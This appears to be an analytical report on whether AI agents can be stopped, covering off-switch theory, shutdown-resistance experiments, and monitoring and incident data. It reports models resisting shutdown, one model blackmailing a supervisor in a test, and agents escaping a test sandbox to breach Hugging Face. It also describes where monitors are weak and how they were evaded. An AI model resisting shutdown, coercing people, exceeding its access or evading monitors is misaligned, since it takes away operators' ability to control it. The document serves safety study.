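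How strongly a system tends to resist being stopped depends on its other goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent may have many goals, and that some, such as respecting people's wishes, could count against resisting. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals, so an agent about to cause one may have a reason to accept a stop. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related doubt about a well-known formal argument by Turner and colleagues on how many possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. Even if most possible goals do, that reveals little about the goals that training gives a system.

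These objections count against the claim that every capable system will resist being stopped. They are less reassuring about an agent with one dominant task, such as paying the wholesaler's invoices.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether designers could remove the incentive to resist. Their model has one person and one machine. The machine's aim is to do whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

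- act at once, bypassing the person
- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the machine off

Suppose the machine is the wholesaler's agent and the action is a payment. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the invoice is genuine. Paying a genuine invoice is worth +10 to the firm, and paying a forged one is worth −20. Paying at once therefore has an average value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2, while switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for an accountant who always judges correctly, she allows the genuine payment and stops the forged one, so waiting has an average value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

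The agent has no reason to disable its off-switch here, because it aims to benefit the firm and the accountant stops only payments that would harm the firm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any machine that is unsure whether its action is good or bad does best by leaving the switch alone, provided the person always judges correctly.

But the accountant may make mistakes. If she errs one time in five, she allows 80% of genuine payments and 20% of forged ones. Waiting is then worth (0.8 × 0.6 × 10) + (0.2 × 0.4 × −20) = 3.2, which is still the best option. But if the agent is certain that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth 10 and waiting only 8, because the accountant would wrongly stop one genuine payment in five.

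| Chance that the invoice is genuine | Accountant's errors | Pay at once | Switch off | Propose and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% | One in five | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
| 100% | One in five | **10** | 0 | 8 |

The agent doesn't need to be fully certain to bypass the accountant. If the accountant errs this often, waiting for her is the best option only while the agent puts the chance that the invoice is genuine between about 33% and 89%. Below that range it does better by switching off, and above it by paying without asking. This is dangerous because the agent may be confident and wrong. If a good forgery leads it to put the chance at 95%, it will pay the invoice without giving the accountant a chance to stop it.

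It is sometimes sensible for a system to bypass its off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that can disregard a toddler's judgment can disregard an adult's for the same reason, if it estimates that the adult errs often enough.

Making an agent unsure about everything doesn't solve the problem, because the agent becomes easy to stop but much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness is greater for machines with more actions to choose from.

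The game also assumes that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information about what is good. If the agent could check for itself whether the invoice was genuine, checking before deciding would be worth 6, compared with 3.2 for waiting. This would give it a reason to disable its off-switch until it had checked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that an agent's deference depends on who has access to which information, as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

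Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might hold, and shows that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine may avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome, because each may see something the other doesn't. For example, an agent that has read a supplier's message might expect the accountant to stop a good payment because the accountant hasn't read it.

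The game gives designers a goal, which is to build a machine that serves people and is realistic about how well it understands what they want. It can't show whether a particular language model meets that goal.

### What the theorems prove

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies a narrower danger, that a system might learn from past interruptions to avoid future ones. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot could learn to disable its off-switch in the same way.

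Orseau and Armstrong prove that some learning methods avoid this. One is Q-learning, which values each action on the assumption that the system will choose the best available action next. A system trained this way comes to behave as if nobody will interrupt it again, even after repeated interruptions. Sarsa, a similar method, does pick up the bias because it learns from the actions the system takes, including those people force on it. A simple change to the method removes the bias. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that designers could, in principle, make even an ideal learner interruptible in this sense, though no real computer could run one.

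The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the system can always get from any situation to any other, and interruptions that leave it enough chances to explore. It also depends on the system behaving as if no more interruptions will come. A language model that has read about off-switches does not have that assumption built in. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, uses a simplified version of safe interruptibility and warns that this property can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. It also notes that policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible unless modified.

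Thornley's three theorems are about agents that look ahead. He asks what follows if an agent with a shutdown button has preferences that meet some ordinary-looking conditions, such as being consistent and taking account of at least the next step.

He first proves that an agent will try to keep people from pressing its button if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers that. Only an agent with no preference either way will reliably leave the button alone.

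The second theorem suggests that such neutrality is hard to combine with usefulness. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more of them to fewer. It has six possible short runs, in which it shuts down early after finding zero to five facts, and six possible long runs with the same range of results. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent is neutral between a short run with three facts and a long run with four, it can't also be neutral between that short run and a long run with five, because it prefers five facts to four. The same is true of every short run, so the agent can be neutral about at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, which gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

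The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would forgo discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. Thornley shows that it would also forgo 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if staying on would let it discover the 101. People want patient agents because they can carry out long projects, but more patient agents will also give up more to avoid a shutdown.

Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button can be only part of the solution. Trainers can penalise every kind of tampering they think of, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned to avoid tampering in general or only the kinds they penalised. An aversion strong enough in training may also fail to prevent tampering later, when the agent has a chance to achieve far more than it could in training.

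Thorstad replies that what an agent prefers in general can differ from what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request. This is a good answer to the fear that an agent will disobey an order to stop, but it does less to show that an agent won't keep people from giving one. For example, an obedient agent could still learn to act where the order can't reach it.

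Researchers have proposed agents that avoid one or more of Thornley's conditions. Thornley himself proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a long run and a short one, even if one of them becomes slightly better. According to *The Veto Variable*, this agent would not need to be uncertain about its goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences and uncertainty about goals with a scale of values on which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. One of its requirements is that an agent told to shut down always has a better option than blocking the shutdown.

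*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores the unusual idea of making shutdown the system's goal. Thornley's first theorem points to a risk, because such an agent would try to get someone to press its shutdown button, perhaps by misbehaving. Perez reviewed the engineering work on shutdown resistance and found real progress but no robust solution.

### Experiments with unfinished tasks

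Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. By his account, they gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

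Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because those models had instructions to finish the problems and none to accept the shutdown. The more troubling results came after Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

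Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind objected that the models might have been confused by conflicting instructions. When they explained to three leading models how to comply with the shutdown, all resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. If the models had been trying to survive, that reason should have made them resist more.

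Defenders of the experiment can reply that Schlatter and colleagues had already clarified the instruction, and Grok 4 still resisted two times out of three. The objection probably does explain the motive, since the models seem to have been trying to finish their work. But it is less reassuring for someone who has to order a stop, such as the wholesaler's accountant, who at 14:07 has no time to find the exact wording that works on her model.

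Thorstad is also cautious because the experiment used only one task, in which carrying on harmed nobody, and because most of the resistance that remained under the clearer instructions came from one model. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this is weak evidence about what a system would do when carrying on would cause a catastrophe.

He takes the same view of a more famous experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

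A broader study, *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), found blackmail in only 0.3% of runs in its blackmail scenarios. It put 21 agents into realistic scenarios that contained no malicious instructions but gave the agent a possible motive to misbehave. Another model judged whether the agent did anything risky, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. Agents took a risky action in 15.8% of runs where the motive was to resist a shutdown or a restriction, compared with 26.0% where it was to save effort and an average of 20.9% across all the scenarios.

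The 15.8% covers all kinds of risky action, so the share of agents that tried to block a stop may be much lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate is below average because developers have worked so hard to train models not to resist shutdown. If so, the result depends on the kind of trained aversion that Thornley doubts will hold in unfamiliar situations.

### Results on models from 2026

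In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that largely removes doubt about who is asking the model to stop. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using six kinds of request, from a plain "stop now" to a notice of an emergency elsewhere in the company.

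Most models usually stopped. The failure rate across all seven was 0.8% on a set of software repairs, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The results on the command-line tasks varied most between models:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
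|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4.6 did far better than Grok 4 had in the maths experiment, but their tests were too different to show whether xAI fixed the problem.

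When the model failed to stop on the programming benchmarks, it usually just issued its next command. In one kind of request, the agent was told that it had used 95% of its computing budget and must terminate immediately. Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry, responding that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Confusion about who was asking doesn't explain all the failures. In about 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, the model did not stop even after it had checked the signature and confirmed that the request came from its operator. These cases made up less than 1% of all tests in those sessions.

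Without a signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of tests, though it stopped for only one of the 32 fake requests that the researchers hid in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real request but stopped for 26 of the fakes. An attacker could exploit this to switch off an agent guarding a network. A firm that relies on its agents to obey stop requests therefore has to give them a way to recognise real ones.

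Biyani and colleagues measured only the models' replies. They blocked every command the models issued, and they counted a model as stopping if it chose that option, although there was no real process to halt. They also did not test whether an agent would try to keep people from ordering a stop, and they point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering one would have scored perfectly.

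Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Lee and colleagues note that audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The models' average estimates were about 95% and 98% for the two programming benchmarks, but 79% for the developer sessions, close to the 81% for transcripts from real use. The results from the developer sessions are therefore probably the best guide to everyday behaviour.

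### Measuring how common resistance is

In published tests, the rate at which models resist being stopped ranges from zero to 95%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the request. The best way to narrow that range would be to record real stops. Firms could log every order to halt an agent, what the agent did between the order and the halt, and any earlier attempt it made to influence the decision. If several developers published their counts, people would also have a rate for ordinary use.

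A developer would need records of many orders to stop to show that an agent rarely resists them. If an agent obeyed all of 3,000 independent orders, its true rate of resistance could still be about one in 1,000. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 orders without a failure.

Ordinary stops would still reveal little about a system with unusual goals or much at stake. Biyani and colleagues recommend testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals, and letting agents influence whether anyone orders a stop. Researchers could also raise the value of the unfinished task in steps. Thornley's argument suggests that resistance to being stopped should rise as the task becomes more valuable. If it did not, that would count against applying his theorems to language models.

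It is also unclear whether more capable models resist being stopped more often. The most capable models resisted most often in the maths experiment before anyone told them to comply, but GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, both leading models, were among those that resisted least often when they could check a signature. Testing several generations of models from one developer on the same unpublished tasks would help show which pattern is typical.

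### A stop that doesn't need the system's consent

Firms have to design their off-switches before this evidence exists, and even a low rate of resistance matters when there are many agents. If a firm asked 1,200 agents to stop, about as many as took part in the July incident, and they behaved as GPT-5.6-Sol did on the command-line tasks, about four would carry on. If they behaved like Qwen 3.8, about 140 would.

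A stop should therefore use controls that the system can't alter, such as revoking its credentials from an account it can't use, or having the model's servers reject its requests. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents with its own defences, without needing their cooperation. By contrast, the web-page signals that Lee and colleagues tested work only if an agent obeys them.

Cooperation is still useful because it makes an orderly stop possible. A firm could send the agent a signed request to stop, then cut off its access 20 seconds later regardless of its reply. The freight company's agent could make about nine more tool calls in that time. If the agent already seems to be working against its operators, they should skip the request and cut off its access at once.

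These controls also depend on the person who decides when to use them. An agent that can't tamper with the off-switch may still influence that person through its reports, as in the Brown University scenario, where the agent sends its operator false logs. That person needs at least one source of information that the agent can't edit.

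## Whether anyone will know in time and act

An off-switch works only if someone notices a problem, decides it justifies a stop, and has the authority to order one. In the freight example, an employee happened to see a strange email about 20 minutes after the agent read the thief's instructions, and by then the agent had made about 530 more calls. A company that runs thousands of agents can't count on someone happening to look, so it uses software to watch them.

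### How software watches an agent

The software that monitors an AI system is usually another AI model. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI models can do, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors while they train, test and deploy AI systems.

The monitor reads a copy of the agent's tool requests and their results, usually along with its written reasoning, and scores how suspicious they look. The firm decides in advance what happens at each score. Suppose the freight company's monitor scores each action from 0 to 100, alerts a person at 50, holds the action for approval at 70 and blocks it at 90. A request to release a container to a haulier the company has never used might score 75, so the container would stay in the yard until someone approved its release.

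A check before the action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. If each check takes half a second, the freight agent's 2,400 calls take 20 minutes longer. The monitor also has to assess each action without evidence from the agent's later actions.

Checking an agent's actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent. The monitor can read a whole session at once, and the firm can use a slower, more careful model to do the checking. But by then the action has already happened. In an April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic described an extensive system for checking afterwards what its own staff's agents had done, and called it a significant defence against threats that the company can recover from. Deleting a file that has a backup would be one example.

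What a monitor can catch also depends on what it reads. One of Anthropic's monitors reads only what the model produces, and another also reads the text the model received. Only the second kind could have seen the thief's instructions in the shipping document. A firm needs to watch what the model does as well as what it writes, because written reasoning may be untruthful and even a sincere refusal may not last. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models refused a malicious request in writing and later began to act on it, often starting with a harmless-looking step such as inspecting a file. The refusal did not stop the program, which kept asking the model for its next step.

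Monitors mostly find the kinds of failure they were designed to detect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can find others by using a reasoning model to study users' responses in real conversations and identify what went wrong. Trying a model on a small scale first can also help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, which the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

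### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

Dangerous sessions are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

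| Dangerous sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

Catching every dangerous session would barely change the reviewers' workload, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would reduce it to about 18 hours a day.

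Anthropic faces this problem internally. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the monitor for its coding agents raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

By April, Anthropic's filter was discarding 95% of the flags from one of its monitors. To test the filter, Anthropic planted five transcripts from a practice attack in a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. If the invented company's filter performed the same way, its reviewers would receive about 50 alerts a day, seven of them true. They could manage that number, but the filter would have discarded two of the nine real dangers. Anthropic also reports that its filter held back two real incidents in which Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers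 of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, but the filter probably gave priority to more dangerous behaviour.

People grow careless when almost nothing they check is dangerous. Anthropic's coding tool usually asks users to approve unfamiliar commands before it runs them. The company considers this review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, because users rarely see a malicious one. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without approval.

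### How much an agent does before it stops

Suppose an agent takes one action a second, its monitor needs ten minutes to detect a problem, and the halt takes 35 seconds, as it can at OpenAI. The agent takes 600 actions before anyone knows and another 35 before it stops. An instant halt would prevent only the last 35, while detecting the problem after one minute instead of ten would prevent 540.

This assumes that someone orders the halt as soon as the alert arrives. OpenAI changed its procedure after the Hugging Face breach. As Axios describes it, a monitor reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they used the full half hour, the agent would take 2,435 actions. The rule does at least require staff who are still unsure by then to stop the agent.

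OpenAI wants to shut agents down automatically in severe cases, which would remove the half-hour delay. But if the invented company automatically halted every session its monitor flagged, it would interrupt about 1,000 harmless ones a day. It could reserve automatic halts for the highest scores and for work that can safely stop halfway. A person would probably still need to decide whether to halt a hospital's prescribing agent.

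OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. But the company overhauled its response after learning how that breach happened, so the claim is weaker evidence about how it would handle a new kind of incident.

### Predicting trouble a few steps ahead

Some researchers hope to raise the alarm before any harm occurs. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to a client. Each step looks normal, but together they may leak private data. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a monitor that follows the whole sequence, tracking the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone.

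The monitor combines these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". It then looks up how often earlier agents at that level on the same type of task committed a violation within the next few steps. For an agent doing research or correspondence, the chance of a violation within five steps is 85% once it reaches the second level. For an agent fixing code, the chance is below 5% at any level. The monitor intervenes when the chance passes a set threshold.

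In the test, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. An AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Perez cites the monitor's result as evidence that people can detect an agent's gradual drift into harm.

The design supports a more modest conclusion. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and tested the monitor on 72 of those runs. The monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and raised four false alarms in 34 safe runs. They identified violations mainly by which tools the agent used, so an agent that read private data and then sent an email could count as a violator even if it had removed everything private from the email. They acknowledge this limitation.

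By this definition, all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 runs on technical tasks. Flagging every run except the technical ones, without looking at what any agent did, would therefore have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The monitor did almost exactly the same. A better test would use tasks on which some agents leak data and others don't.

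The false-alarm rate of 11.8% is also far too high for ordinary use. More than half of the test runs contained a violation, but only 10 in a million of the invented company's sessions are dangerous. The company would face about 118,000 false alerts a day.

### What Anthropic's monitors catch

Anthropic's February report gave a detection rate of 91% for its coding monitor, based on 187 simulated runs containing subtle attacks. The April report covers a wider range of tests. These are its results for the monitor that reads both what the model receives and what it produces:

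| Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Secret side tasks, attempted by a model that reasons at length | 97% |
| A hard set of test cases for monitors | 87% |
| The same cases after a long stretch of harmless text | 63% |
| The same cases with long harmless stretches before and after | 32% |
| Attack strategies that a METR tester devised with moderate effort | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best strategy | About 0% |
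| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The rate depends on how well the attack suits the monitor's weaknesses, so no single number sums up these results. Anthropic considers the 32% less realistic than the other results because, in practice, the monitor reads a long session many times as it unfolds. The company also thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find the worst weaknesses unaided. But it accepts that its defences rely considerably on secrecy and would work less well against a model that someone had taught to get round them.

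These rates apply only to what the monitor reads. In April it sampled a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common agents took consequential actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. At 0.2%, the monitor would have about an even chance of reading at least one of an agent's first 350 exchanges.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blogger's summary of the company's next report, notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all happened in this thinly sampled traffic. In another incident, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were deleted. Anthropic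 believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled a safety filter and the record of what the filter would have caught. Both stayed off for eleven months, until April 2026. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

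Both leading American developers have since widened their monitoring. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it now checks most other internal use of its frontier agents afterwards. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to all tests of its most capable models and all their training by trial and reward.

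### How people have stopped AI systems so far

To find evidence from outside the laboratories, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. It held 1,480 entries in May 2026, and he used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. Excluding 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents. For each one, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible.

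The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements using his own judgment and rules he had fixed in advance. He also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **No stop** | **972** |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
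| The means existed, but nobody had the authority to require a stop | 506 |
| The technology for a stop was missing | 126 |
| **Stopped** | **241** |
| A company or other private body withdrew the system | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop worked | 32 |

The 972 unstopped incidents include some in which people did withdraw the system, because Perez counts a withdrawal as a stop only if it interrupts the harm. In 2016, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. That incident counts as unstopped because the harm was already over. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay the same year counts as a stop because Tay was still producing racist messages.

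COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, and switching it off would have been technically easy. But the courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and no other body had the job of doing so.

The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision. Among these, Perez found 35 incidents in which a way to stop the system was possible in principle but missing. In 30 of them, the technology to stop it was missing, and in only five was it the authority. But his category includes self-driving cars and robots, and only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents, so the study offers little evidence about agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

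Perez also acknowledges that the database contains only reported incidents, and that stops that quietly prevent harm are less likely to make the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring (2026)* likewise describes the underreporting of AI harms as systemic. The true share of harmful systems that people stop could therefore be well above 20%.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because he thought the main gap was the lack of a legal duty to remove such content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. A reader who thinks the main gap is the lack of software that can reliably screen it out would count many of these cases as missing technology.

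The count of 340 unused stops is also uncertain. If a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could make it do so, a coder could reasonably record either an available stop or missing authority. The two models disagreed on this boundary in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, so 340 may be too high.

Even allowing for these doubts, decisions by companies, officials and courts ended far more of the recorded incidents than built-in stops did. For most kinds of harm in the database, giving someone the power and duty to use an existing switch would probably have helped more than adding another.

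### When nobody presses the button

People may fail to use an off-switch that works and is within reach. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on Boston's transit network. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than 20 minutes. A couple of them pulled at him briefly, but no rider pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

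The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but reminding riders takes little effort. Transit officials in Washington once kept quiet about their escalators' stop buttons because they feared pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

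Unlike those riders, airline pilots have training and a duty to act. If a plane's approach to the runway is unstable, for example too fast, the pilot must break off the landing and try again, which is called a go-around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report finding that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Most of the others presumably land without an accident, which makes it easier for pilots to continue the next time. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

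Someone watching AI agents is in a similar position. Most alerts are false, and a needless halt annoys customers immediately, while nobody may ever know about a disaster that a halt prevented. Perez draws on research showing that people lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely needs them, and tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. One study he cites reviewed 41 policies requiring people to oversee automated decisions and concluded that people can't perform the checks those policies rely on.

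The person who sees the danger may also lack the authority to stop it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. An AI company could likewise let the engineer on the night shift order a shutdown, and promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith.

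### Timing the response

Companies could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how their monitoring performs from start to finish. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that they report four things:

- the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer
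- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their after-the-fact monitoring. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this reveals little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

The tests would have to be much larger than Anthropic's trial with five planted transcripts. Four successes out of five are consistent with a true rate between about 30% and 99%. With 300 planted attacks, a result of 80% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Some of the attacks should come from people who know how the monitor works, since the METR tester's best strategy almost always got past it.

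Companies should also continue the exercise after the alert. The drill across several firms could cover this stage if the organisers planted attacks without warning the responders and mixed in harmless sessions that look suspicious. If the responders stopped nearly every planted attack before its first irreversible action and rarely interrupted harmless work, the argument that a stop comes too late would be much weaker, at least for the kinds of attack tested.

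For real incidents, companies could record when the harm began, when the first alert arrived, when somebody decided to act and when the system stopped. Perez's count of 340 unused stops doesn't distinguish people who never noticed the problem from people who noticed and did nothing. Better monitoring would help the first group, while the second would need clearer authority, more practice or a rule to stop when in doubt.

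## What records showed after real incidents had been stopped

Investigators have now studied several real incidents closely enough to test the claim that stopping a system reveals little about what it has done. The best documented is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Both companies involved and outside researchers have published accounts of it, with dates that let readers work out who knew what at each point.

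### An earlier stop at OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure its models' full hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet.

OpenAI had two warnings before the breach, according to the technical report it published on 26 August. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages in the shared software store. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

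A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a replacement and blocked the weakness that had given the agents control.

The stop worked for about two days. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

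Critics of relying on an off-switch alone would expect something like this, since OpenAI restarted the tests without understanding what had gone wrong. But it did have a record of the agents' messages, which staff had found on 27 June. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board when they dealt with the outage. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company already had the information, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it, so a better log would not have fixed this.

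### How two companies found they had the same incident

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the Hugging Face worker programs that process users' datasets. They also copied four private collections of the company's code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, then rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that its staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. AI models helped them turn it into a timeline and a list of stolen credentials in hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

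Hugging Face could tell from this log that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model the agents used or who was running them. The company suggested that the attacker had either tricked a commercial model into helping or used an open-weight model without restrictions, but neither turned out to be true. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customers' data.

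On 17 July, OpenAI got in touch with Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

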